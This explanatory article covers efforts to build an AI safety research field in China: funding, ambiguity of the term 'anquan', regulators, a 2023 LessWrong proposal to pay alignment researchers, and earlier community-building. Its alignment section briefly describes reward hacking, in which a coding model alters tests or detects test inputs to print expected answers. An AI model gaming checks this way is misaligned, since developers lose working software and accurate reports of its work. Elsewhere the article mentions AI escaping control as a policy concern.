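# Building an AI safety research community in China: funding, elite opinion and policy

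## Which people, institutions and ideas does the question involve?

Chinese universities, laboratories and companies do AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that technical research on the dangers of the most capable systems has a long history in the United States but is relatively new in China. In 2023, a Chinese writer on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, argued that donors should pay to expand the field in China. The writer expected the money to create jobs and the jobs to create a respected community, which would eventually change what China's leaders think and do.

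### The research itself

*Field-building* is deliberate work to create a research field. It includes paying salaries, training students, starting workshops and journals, and giving the subject enough standing that ambitious graduate students can choose it without harming their careers. Standing is a current problem in China. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported that many researchers had done safety work in their own time and on their own initiative. One of them, Fu, told the site that people need to know such research "won't hold their careers back".

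*Technical alignment research* aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One problem it addresses is reward hacking. For example, a company may train a model to write software by rewarding every program that passes a set of automatic tests. The model can then earn rewards without producing working software, by altering the tests or by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the right answers. Each time this succeeds, training makes the model more likely to do it again. Researchers try to detect reward hacking, design rewards that are harder to cheat, and find out whether a model that cheats at programming goes on to cheat at other tasks. Chinese developers also work on the problem. In October 2026, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered the AI company DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking. The newsletter is published by Concordia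 AI, a Beijing organisation that does safety research, consulting and model evaluation.

*Frontier AI safety* is a wider category than alignment and covers severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) also includes narrow systems in dangerous domains, such as models for bioengineering, and treats alignment as one research direction among several. Others are robustness (whether a model behaves reliably under attack), monitoring (testing for dangerous abilities, or explaining what happens inside a model) and "systemic safety", which includes work on cyberattacks, scientific misuse and watermarking. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will help make a nerve agent is doing frontier safety work but not alignment research. Concordia's counts of Chinese research cover the whole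 category, whereas the 2023 argument was about alignment.

### Why "AI safety in China" is ambiguous

The Chinese term for AI safety is 人工智能安全, and its last word, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security". Concordia uses "safety" to mean protection against broad harm from AI systems, and "security" to mean protection of the systems themselves against attack or theft. In official Chinese usage, *anquan* also has a political sense. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a survey of government-linked Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, cites Sheehan's view that this phrase historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

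The practical effect is visible in the rules for chatbots. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined a set of "AI safety" standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity, and must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. A leading body in the drafting helped write one set of sample questions, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a 2024 draft as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, with a note that the standard deals primarily with content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Other risks on the list are common concerns abroad too.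 CSET's notes to a related standard mention algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

Test suites also mix political risks with other kinds. FlagEval, an evaluation platform of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), checks under the same heading whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it helps with cyberattacks. CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry, published a safety benchmark in April 2024 with topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the benchmark's update in the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination, where models make things up. But CAICT's 2025 report on AI *anquan* names "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-improving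 models.

Colville takes this as a warning to Western observers, including Sheehan, who think Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because official use of the term can have begun to include extreme risks, as Sheehan claims, while most testing under that name still concerns political content. A document's title doesn't show which of these it covers, so one has to read the test items.

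Statistics also depend on how the field is defined. A count of everyone who publishes under 人工智能安全 includes people who build content filters and people who secure databases, while a count of only alignment researchers is much smaller. Concordia's 2024 method uses a definition between the two. A paper qualifies if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it studies large models or AI for science. A "key research group" needs at least one person who is among the last two or three authors, where the senior researcher's name usually goes, on at least three qualifying papers.

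Small changes in such rules affect the totals. Concordia listed 13 key groups in October 2023. The following spring it judged that interest had grown, but it listed only 11 because it had raised its standard for inclusion. It dropped five groups, merged two and added four. Its rules also leave out much interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), because many researchers in that field use small models. Concordia left ByteDance off its map of Chinese research cities because the staff who had done the relevant work were in the United States.

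The number of papers also doesn't show how many research jobs exist. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) makes this point about Concordia's newer figures, and adds that China's donation statistics have a category for scientific research but none for AI safety. Public spending is just as hard to classify, because a city's budget line for AI *anquan* could pay for a censorship filter, a data-protection audit or a test for loss of control. A total for "AI safety spending" therefore means little unless its author says which of these it includes.

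### Who does the research, and who pays

Most of the groups on Concordia's 2024 list belong to universities, mainly in Beijing (Tsinghua and Peking University) and Shanghai (Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong). Next come state-backed laboratories, which are research institutes funded wholly or mainly by the government. Some train their own large models. Shanghai AI Lab's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, but it has also built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on topics such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its director, Zhou Bowen, speaks publicly about loss of control over AI. BAAI develops large models and runs what may be China's most prestigious AI conference, which has included a separate forum on safety with foreign speakers. Peng Cheng Lab supplies computing power and has done some safety work, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts*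 cites its military links as a reason for foreigners to avoid it.

Companies also do some of the research. ByteDance's responsible-AI team has published work on making models forget dangerous or unwanted material. According to AI Safety in China, Alibaba's report on its safety measures covers alignment and attack testing as well as content screening, so the ambiguity of *anquan* also appears in corporate work.

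The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's general funder of basic science, has some grant programmes relevant to AI safety. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research more directly and, together with the city of Beijing, pays for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Beijing and Shanghai have each set up bodies with "AI safety" in their names, and firms pay their own staff. Hardly any of these funders exists to promote safety, and most give priority to making AI more capable.

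### Who turns advice into rules

Authority over AI is scattered. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the division of labour roughly as follows.

| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator and main online censor; clears generative AI services before public release |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards; parent of CAICT |
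| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment, computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks on AI |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, critical infrastructure, intelligence |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee; writes AI safety frameworks and standards |
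| CAICT | State think tank; tests models and advises regulators |

The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most power to stop a model from reaching the public, but no agency combines such power with specialist skill in judging frontier risks. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's self-declared counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself.

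*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) finds that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company policy staff did most to shape China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Xi set the general direction, though outsiders often imagine that he dictates the rules. In 2020, for instance, a magazine article drew on research by Chinese labour sociologists to describe how delivery apps' algorithms endangered riders. The public was furious, and within a year the draft rules on algorithms included protections for such workers.

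That is about as clear a case of research influencing regulation as the record offers, but it has limits as a model for alignment researchers. The sociologists were addressing a popular grievance, and they added provisions to a regulation whose core purpose was to control online content. The scholars whom the Carnegie Endowment (2023) named as notable in these debates, including Zhang Linghan and Xue Lan, work on law, policy and society, and none of them is a machine-learning engineer.

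Technical experts can influence policy more directly through standards, which they write with people from industry, universities and government. In 2026 Zhou Bowen, a laboratory director who worries about loss of control, became chair of a new standards group on AI safety, apparently part of TC260. Its vice-chairs include people from CAICT and from a research institute of the public security ministry, which oversees the police, according to AI Safety in China. The group also includes people from cybersecurity bodies. At its first meeting, on March 31, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

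### How advice reaches the leadership

Some of the channels through which scholars reach policymakers are public. Xue Lan heads a Tsinghua institute on the international governance of AI and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. The foreign ministry has little technical capacity of its own, so it relies heavily on his institute. Legal scholars publish complete draft AI laws in the hope that legislators will borrow from them. Zhang Linghan, lead author of one such draft, has also argued her case in People's Daily and Legal Daily, newspapers that officials read.

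Think tanks, universities and the state news agency also send short internal reports up the hierarchy, which the public never sees. A leader may return one with a written instruction that officials then have to act on. Outsiders seldom learn which reports got through, so they can easily miss this kind of influence or imagine it where there was none.

The most senior body involved is the Politburo, the two dozen or so top figures in the Communist Party. It holds periodic study sessions, where an invited specialist typically lectures before the general secretary speaks. In 2025 it held its first meeting devoted to AI development and safety since 2018. Officials throughout the bureaucracy learn from such a session that a subject matters, but not who persuaded the leaders to take it up. For everyday access, Asia Society points to two members of the Politburo Standing Committee: Cai Qi, Xi's chief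 of staff, whose posts place him above the CAC, and Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science and technology. Neither is a technical specialist, so somebody has to explain findings about model behaviour in terms they can use.

### What would count as a change in elite opinion

*Elite opinion* here means the views of the senior scientists, policy advisers, company heads and officials whose judgement shapes decisions. Claims that these views have shifted are hard to prove, partly because individual statements vary so widely. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must stay under human control. That same month, his foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The two positions are compatible, but an observer who had heard only one would badly misjudge Chinese opinion.

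A better test of whether opinion is changing is to track the same people or institutions over time on a narrow question, such as whether loss of control deserves high priority now. As a baseline, one major state-affiliated think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that policymakers have a similar outlook and largely see AI as powerful but governable. It would be a change if the think tank moved the risk to the top of its ranking, or if a company delayed a profitable release or a ministry moved money because of that risk.

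Public remarks by people who have not spoken about AI safety before are some evidence that elite opinion is changing. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, another leading developer, have both recently discussed artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation in public. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre, presents this as a sign of emerging consensus, though the two men may have held these views privately for years. Another warning from someone like Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Lab, would be much weaker evidence, since he co-wrote a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence in 2021.

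## Why might paying technical researchers change what leaders think?

In April 2023, Chinese regulators proposed guidelines for AI models. The LessWrong writer Lao Mein argued in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that some Western readers were misreading the proposal when they hoped it meant Beijing would join a treaty to limit AI, since a state can regulate its nuclear power stations without wanting to give up nuclear weapons. He thought Chinese leaders would worry about AI when Chinese experts did, but he knew of hardly any experts who were worried. A month later, in *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (unrelated to Concordia's similarly named newsletter), he proposed getting such experts by hiring them.

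Across the two posts and his replies to readers, the argument has four links:

1. Money creates jobs. Donors pay people in China to do technical alignment research.
2. Jobs create a respected community. Good salaries attract able people, and others begin to see alignment as a serious career.
3. The community changes elite opinion. Senior scientists and advisers pick up its concerns from colleagues and friends.
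4. Elite opinion changes policy. Leaders who rely on Chinese experts act on what those experts now believe.

### From salaries to standing

Some of Lao Mein's evidence came from conversations with coworkers at small companies. When he told them about AI risk, they rarely denied it. They usually said that it sounded interesting and that they might change jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, then went back to work. He concluded that people stayed out of the field because it had no jobs, and that more persuasion wouldn't help. He told another reader that a subject nobody can make a career in remains a "cool but easily forgotten idea". Even a faint prospect of a job would make people think harder about AI risk, so a few paid jobs could affect many people who never apply.

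He wrote that the best way to raise a field's status is to "overpay researchers and have them tell their friends". He described a culture in which a salary shows what someone's work is worth and people look down on volunteers, because anyone with valuable skills would charge for them. Advocates who only made speeches about AI risk therefore seemed to be only pretending to have a profession. This was part of his complaint about the existing groups, most of which had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. He wanted the new researchers to do open-ended work in an area that outsiders could easily recognise as science, such as interpretability.

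### From standing to policy

When a reader asked how ideas enter Party circles, Lao Mein listed expert opinion, officials' conversations with engineer friends, the general mood among scientists in a field, and opinion pieces by influential writers. He believed China's elites think like engineers and take ideas seriously, but get them mostly from Chinese experts. Another reader, a Westerner who had done business in China, said that most senior leaders were engineers who could follow a technical argument in private conversation and were good at telling sound experts from unsound ones. Lao Mein fully agreed.

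The list is plausible, but the scholars with the most access to leaders so far work on law and policy. Alignment researchers would need to gain access themselves or persuade people who already have it.

### Why he ranked influence above results

Lao Mein argued that funding alignment research in China would help build a community that could sway the elite, and might also help solve the alignment problem. He thought influencing the elite was more important and more urgent, because earlier community-building had achieved little and a new field takes time to change senior people's minds.

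His remarks about treaties explain the ranking. He asked readers to imagine the Saudi king calling the American president to negotiate limits on social media to prevent the end of the world. If no American experts shared the king's fear, the president would suspect a trick or a delusion. He thought Chinese leaders in 2023 would react the same way to an American warning about AI. If Washington seemed sincere, Beijing's best move would be to extract concessions, above all over Taiwan, and then secretly break the agreement. The Americans might even send China their best safety research, which it could use to build stronger systems.

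On this view, China can import safety techniques, but experts whom its leaders trust have to come from within the country. Lao Mein estimated that fewer than ten people in China were doing alignment research, so hiring ten beginners would at least double the field there, while adding little to alignment research worldwide.

However, the influence he hoped for depends on all four links holding. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Useful research needs only the jobs and people able to do them, so ranking influence first makes sense only if a change in Chinese policy would be worth several times as much as the research.

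### What ten researchers would cost

Lao Mein's figures were rough guesses in reply to readers. They give the following yearly salary bills.

| Ten hires | Pay each | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Competent graduates whom Western firms would also hire | about $30,000 | about $300,000 |
| PhDs on what he considered a high wage | $50,000 to $100,000 | $500,000 to $1 million |
| Top machine-learning graduates from the best universities | $100,000 or more | $1 million or more |

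In his best-known comparison, he said his "gut feeling" was that ten college graduates doing alignment work in Shanghai would build more of a field than ten expatriates in Beijing whose job was "field building". The claim rests on the idea that researchers make a field look real and organisers don't. It doesn't depend on graduates being the cheapest group, because he compared equal numbers of people. He offered no measure of how much field either group would build, and the salary figures don't provide one.

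The figures also fit badly with Lao Mein's own theory of prestige. He considered $30,000 good money, having once lived comfortably enough on $12,000 a year, but it was also his estimate of the going rate for a competent graduate. Paying the market rate fills a post without giving anyone a reason to boast about it. Even $100,000 might not impress the best graduates if, as he vaguely remembered, they already started at that level. A donor would then have to spend well over $1 million a year to overpay ten of these graduates, whose choices others notice. Lao Mein guessed that star researchers would cost a few million dollars each. One star at $2 million would cost more than six times as much as ten graduates at $30,000.

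Researchers need computing power as well as salaries, although interpretability work on small models would keep the computing bill down. New graduates also need a supervisor who has done alignment research, and by Lao Mein's count China had fewer than ten candidates. They need an employer too. A university or company can offer an office, a recognised name and senior colleagues, while a new organisation has to build all of that, and Chinese law limits how foreign donors can pay for it. Lao Mein expected the government to ignore such a project because it did not yet care about the subject.

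One of his readers suggested creating alignment departments inside existing technology companies, and he liked the idea. This would solve most of the practical problems, but it would also make the researchers dependent on firms that earn their money from more capable models.

### What readers objected to

A reader complained that the first post contained almost no evidence, not even from Chinese newspapers, and asked for links. The second post names no sources either. Lao Mein later promised a post with many citations, but it was to be about why altruism suits China badly, not how experts influence leaders. He also wanted to enter the field himself. He had completed one semester of graduate study and expected to ask for funding after some more courses, so his posts are best read as the testimony of an observant person with a personal stake.

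Another reader, who had left China in 2015, thought Lao Mein was describing one part of a very large country. This reader knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good, and had recently given an interview about AI safety to a Chinese magazine. It drew more than 100,000 views on the messaging app WeChat and only positive comments, and several people got in touch afterwards. That is some evidence against the claim that advocacy fails. Elsewhere in the thread, Lao Mein agreed that people in China were receptive to AI safety, but said they thought about it briefly and then forgot it. Both accounts can be right, since reading an interview takes far less time than changing careers.

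A harder problem is that money may attract the wrong people. Lao Mein had written that he and his coworkers already understood the problem and only wanted a salary for solving it. A reader called Algon replied that many people can say so without producing good work, and that earlier efforts to build the field had drawn in people who made no progress on the core problem. Algon also recalled that when the US government set aside money for nanotechnology, scientists relabelled their existing work and collected the grants. The ambiguity of *anquan* would make this easy in China, for instance for a team that builds content filters. Lao Mein could reply that he cares more about influence than about results, but if researchers who relabelled their work become the respected experts, leaders will hear about their concerns and not about misaligned AI.

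Several readers doubted that leaders needed such experts. One asked why leaders couldn't judge the arguments themselves, given that a ten-minute non-technical talk can explain the main one. This reader blamed the language barrier for China's lack of interest. Lao Mein answered that the ten-minute versions aren't convincing and that "no sane politician" would trust online alarm over their own experts. Another reader asked why Chinese leaders, if they take ideas so seriously, wouldn't listen to good reasoning from an American president. Lao Mein replied that rational arguments do influence Beijing, but mostly when they come from Chinese experts.

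His reply gives little reason for ruling out a cheaper route, which is to reach Chinese leaders through serious debate abroad. A reader who had co-written an article on AI risk for a Chinese academic newspaper reported that the pair were invited to write it after they had published in *Time*. The reader also had the impression that Chinese decision-makers, or perhaps their children, read the Western press. If so, debate abroad could reach them without involving any Chinese alignment researchers.

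One reader thought leaders might restrict AI even if they didn't fear losing control of it. The reader argued that the Party wants stability and advanced AI threatens it, so Beijing might welcome a deal that stopped American companies from training larger models. Lao Mein disagreed because he thought China wanted to lead the world in AI and would regard a tie as a defeat, though he acknowledged that Beijing is hard to predict and might do either. His objection makes his own conclusion harder to defend. If leaders are already set on winning, experts may be able to change how China tests and deploys its models, but they will struggle to persuade anyone to slow down.

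### When experts sway governments

Political scientists have a theory about the later links in this chain. The political scientist Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share four things:

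- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy aim

Haas expected such a network to matter most when leaders are uncertain. Leaders who face a technical problem they don't understand, often after a crisis has disrupted their usual ways of working, turn to specialists to explain causes, predict the results of different policies, and sometimes tell them where their own interests lie. Specialists have even more influence when a government regulates a subject for the first time and its leaders have no firm opinions. Their training and prestige give them access to leaders. These conditions favor Lao Mein's proposal, because AI is new, technical and uncertain, and he proposed to buy prestige. Haas also observed that these communities tend to be small, so a few dozen people could be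 enough.

Other parts of Haas's theory support Lao Mein's plan less well. Haas distinguished an epistemic community from a profession, whose members share knowledge without sharing values or a policy aim. Economists are a profession, for instance, but the followers of Keynes can form an epistemic community. People who take alignment jobs for the salary would be a profession in this sense. Haas thought shared values kept experts from telling politicians what they wanted to hear, or what would help the experts' own careers, so a researcher who came for the money has less reason to resist doing so. People can be paid and still believe in the work, and some recruits may come to believe in it on the job, but Lao Mein's plan contains nothing to make that happen.

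Haas added that experts have lasting influence when they gain posts in advisory and regulatory bodies. Well-paid researchers at a laboratory in Shanghai would still be outside the government. To have that influence, some of them would have to join a standards committee, advise a ministry or become regulators.

### When governments pick the experts they want

As Haas acknowledged, leaders may ask experts for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. They may also cite uncertain findings as a reason to wait. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts disagree, leaders tend to decide on political grounds. Both conditions apply fairly well to the danger of losing control of AI. Haas also reported that studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found only slight and temporary influence.

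He drew another limit from a case in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts had been able to agree only in areas away from the main political fight. AI is central to politics in China, where the leadership treats it as a national priority, so experts there probably have more room to influence the details of testing than the pace of development.

Experts can still influence policy when governments select them for political reasons. Haas noted that such advisers have sometimes moved policy towards their own goals. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, described a similar pattern in nuclear arms control, probably the closest parallel to the treaty Lao Mein had in mind. American experts played a key role in creating the shared international understanding behind arms control. They belonged to several factions, united mainly against common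 rivals, and their ideas spread after governments had selected those ideas for political reasons. Politicians were choosing among options the experts had prepared. An alignment community in China might similarly have little effect for years, until leaders had their own reasons to want its proposals.

We can't use the theory to estimate how likely this is. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the theory had hardly developed since 1992, and that most research consisted of single case studies and focused narrowly on scientists. Researchers naturally choose cases in which experts did something worth studying, so we can learn little from these cases about how often respected experts had no influence.

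### How new fields win respect

Sociologists have studied how a new subject gains jobs and standing, which is the earlier part of the chain. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treated intellectual change as something like a social movement, with organisers, recruits and opponents. They proposed that such a movement is more likely to begin when high-status people are unhappy with the main direction of their field. They also proposed that it is more likely to succeed if it has resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, if its members have places to spend time with potential recruits, and if they present their ideas in terms that matter to others in the field.

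Lao Mein understood the need for resources, and he wanted to drop the language of altruism and choose a research topic that looked like ordinary science. But his ten graduates would lack the status to make the field respectable. In Frickel and Gross's account, the sensible first hire is someone like the star researcher at a few million dollars, or better, an eminent professor who is already worried. The host institution, which his figures omit, also becomes more important, because ten graduates in a rented office would mostly miss out on the new students that a professor at Tsinghua meets every year.

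One Chinese case fits this pattern. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, to a small group of scientists who grew concerned in the late 2010s and to established policy figures who spent years positioning themselves. Senior people were involved early, which suggests that junior salaries are not the only place to start, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

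Frickel doubted that good ideas win without help. When Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, asked him who might use the theory, he suggested scientists who believe that good ideas win on their own. He pointed to American climate policy, where sound data was not enough because opponents of regulation organised first. An alignment community in China could also meet organised opposition, for example from companies that see safety rules as a cost, though Lao Mein did not discuss this. Frickel and Gross offered their propositions as a starting point, and *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) fairly criticises them for hardly discussing concrete mechanisms. They also do not indicate how much money a field needs, or for how long.

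### What should happen if he is right

Each link implies something that an observer could look for.

| Link | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money creates jobs | New full-time posts in alignment, filled partly by people who leave commercial AI work | The same people publish the same kind of work under a new label |
| Jobs create a respected community | Strong graduates turn down comparable offers to join, and students apply to work with them | Posts stay empty or people leave quickly for product teams, despite good pay |
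| The community changes elite opinion | Senior figures change their position after contact with Chinese alignment researchers, and cite their work | They change it before the community exists, or cite foreign scientists and foreign events |
| Elite opinion changes policy | Officials adopt a specific proposal from these experts that they had not favoured before | Officials decide first and then appoint experts who agree |

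The order of events matters most in judging whether paying researchers changed leaders' views. Lao Mein expected salaries to come first, then prestige, then elite concern, and finally policy. If eminent scientists became worried first and used their standing to create jobs, the number of researchers and official concern would still rise together as he predicted, but donor-funded salaries would not be the cause. Undated counts of papers or official speeches can't separate these explanations.

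To show that a group of experts influenced a decision, Haas recommended identifying the group's members and their beliefs, tracing whom they advised and when, and asking what the government would have done without them. He also advised comparing organisations where the experts were active with ones where they weren't. For example, if two Chinese standards committees write the same rule on loss of control in the same year, and only one has alignment researchers on it, the researchers probably made little difference to the rule.

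## What did earlier community-building in China achieve?

From about 2018, small groups tried to build an AI safety community in China through reading groups, translations and personal contacts. Lao Mein thought these efforts had failed. In April 2023 he wrote in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, "I see no field", and he wanted donors to pay researchers instead.

Whether he was right depends partly on whether one counts outputs, such as events, translated books and course graduates, or outcomes. His argument is about outcomes, meaning people who took research jobs and wouldn't have otherwise, and organisers have rarely counted these people.

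### A deliberately quiet start

Effective altruists made some of the first organised attempts, and much of this early work taught Westerners about China. In 2018, Brian Tse and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, urged people who knew the movement well to specialise in China. According to Giving Compass, a philanthropy website that summarised their article, they mainly wanted these specialists to help Western organisations coordinate with Chinese work on AI safety and strategy. Todd also oversaw funding and mentoring for one person who studied China full-time and advised Western organisations about it.

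Todd opposed broad outreach in China. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism* (2018), he warned that a movement can rarely undo a bad first impression. For example, many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), although its staff had often said that this wasn't usually the best option. In China, a clumsy start could also attract the attention of censors.

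Todd thought translators would struggle with the basic vocabulary. The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology. One possible term for "existential risk" (生存危机) differs by one character from the Chinese title of the video game series *Resident Evil* (生化危机). The obvious English books to translate were also out of date, because they focused on charity and global health, while Todd and his colleagues had come to care more about global catastrophes.

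Todd proposed talking to a few people at a time instead. He reasoned that someone who puts in ten times as much effort as a casual supporter, and uses it ten times as well, achieves a hundred times as much. He therefore advised organisers to gather about a hundred dedicated people before writing anything in Chinese, and then to test the texts on people they knew before publishing them. He addressed the objection that a movement without publicity can't find its first members by replying that most effective altruists hadn't joined because of the media, and that personal referral was the biggest single route in. But that movement already had books and press coverage in English, so its experience may be a poor guide to starting from nothing in China.

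Letian Wang, a Chinese national living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd but saw two problems. First, he thought people don't absorb ideas easily without something to read, so a few professionally translated texts might help even a small group, although the most likely recruits could read English anyway. Second, personal outreach has its own risks. About ten years earlier, Wang's missionary friends in China had told him that police monitored their meetings and limited them to fewer than 20 people. He didn't know whether this was still true or whether effective altruists would be treated the same way.

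Todd's advice seems to have had a large effect. A commenter in *Question about contacting EAs in China* wrote that it delayed most translation work for many years. Sasha Cooper, a donor to a project described in Manifund's *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, complained that this one "speculative, outdated and honestly mildly insulting" post had held back community-building there. Cooper thought Todd had treated reaching China as a matter of finding the right words, when the movement should have been talking with Chinese people. Neither critic names an abandoned project, so the size of the delay is uncertain.

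*Working on global priorities and outreach in China* (gpcn) reports that a growing group of China specialists helped get two books translated into Chinese: Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, on the alignment problem, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, on existential risk. It still advised against broad outreach. In 2022 the American funder Open Philanthropy started paying people to translate writing on AI safety and related subjects into languages other than English, though the scheme was not specific to Chinese. A later addition to *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content* (Rose and Waldmann, 2022) says that the funder had made around 40 grants and was ending the part-time scheme in November 2023 in favour of full-time projects.

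Todd later wrote that he had underplayed the importance of expanding into new languages. He still wanted a capable team of native speakers to come first, but he thought donors should then invest heavily. He mentioned the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a promising example.

### Who took part

The entry rules of Tianxia Forum, a private online forum, help to explain who joined. It asked applicants for about 20 hours of previous engagement with existential risk and related ideas. They also needed either moderately fluent Mandarin or a strong focus on China, which meant spending at least a fifth of their working time on it. These rules would have admitted a well-read researcher in London who worked on China one day a week, but not a Chinese engineer who had just heard about AI risk.

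Lao Mein described the Tianxia forums as invitation-only and used mostly by expatriates. Across the effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety forums he looked at, most members were foreigners in China or people living outside the country. (Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, who try to improve their own reasoning.) Most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas.

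The China & Global Priorities Group, another part of this network, ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China in 2023. The readings formed the basis of a public guide, *China x AI Reference List August 2025 Update* (2025). The guide helps foreigners who want to understand Chinese AI policy, but it does little for students in China who want to work on alignment.

Outsiders could not easily count the people involved. When someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for a list of active groups in China, the answer in *Question about contacting EAs in China* was that personal connections were the best route.

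### An alignment group that paid its own way

According to Lao Mein, CSAGI was the only group in China doing technical alignment work in April 2023, and its founder, Zhu Xiaohu, was funding it entirely himself. Zhu was working on "ontological crises", a problem that arises when an AI changes its picture of the world and the terms used to define its goal may no longer refer to anything in the new picture. For example, a robot with the goal of protecting people might come to represent the world only as particles. It would then need a rule for deciding which arrangements of particles are people, and a bad rule could lead it to protect something else.

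Zhu approached the problem with model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal languages relate to the structures they describe. He had also mentioned bisimulation to Lao Mein. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes, so a researcher might use bisimulation to find which parts of a new picture play the same role as parts of the old one.

This work was unusual for China, and it went slowly. Zhu commented under Lao Mein's post that the group was short of money and people, but would share its research when it was ready. The group's website had been down for some time.

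Lao Mein thought Zhu couldn't navigate the Western system of non-profit funding. He was puzzled that Chinese effective altruists hadn't helped, and guessed that each side assumed the other would have got in touch if money was needed. Another reader then told Zhu that the China EA people had said they would be interested in funding him. Zhu already had ties to the international field, having helped maintain the Chinese edition of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest. He had no money, and the Chinese effective altruists had some interest in funding him, but they had apparently failed to reach an agreement even though they could easily have found each other.

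This is probably the best evidence for Lao Mein's claim that China lacked "interfaces", people comfortable in both the effective altruist world and Chinese technical circles. But it is a single case, and it doesn't show whether a grant would have produced good research.

### How Concordia AI grew

Concordia AI had more success. Its chief executive is Brian Tse, who wrote the 2018 article with Todd. In its early years, when it was called Concordia Consulting, much of its work was bringing foreign ideas to a Chinese audience. In 2022 it completed what it described as the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Jacob Steinhardt and Max Tegmark, all of whom worked in the West. Concordia's staff translated alignment texts into Chinese to attract an audience.

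Such work could reach important people. Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, two leading figures at BAAI, the state-backed laboratory in Beijing, endorsed the Chinese edition of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, and Zhang discussed the book with Russell at BAAI's annual conference. It was easier for them to support a technical book by a famous computer scientist than a foreign movement with an awkward name.

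In his first post, Lao Mein called Concordia the only significant AI safety group in China and complained that it did only field-building. Concordia soon expanded beyond that. It had published its survey of Chinese safety research by October 2023, and it now also tests models and advises companies. The organiser of a student group in Shanghai has since credited it with "setting the tone" for discussion of AI safety and governance in China.

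Concordia also still explains China to foreigners. In May 2024, Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng appeared on a Carnegie Council podcast called *The State of AI Safety in China*, which is also the title of one of Concordia's reports. According to the podcast's summary, the subject is "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". In *Chinese AI*, another long interview, the host of The Cognitive Revolution introduced Tse's account as one of the most thorough available. Tse and Ng know the field very well, but they have spent years promoting it, so they aren't neutral judges of its progress.

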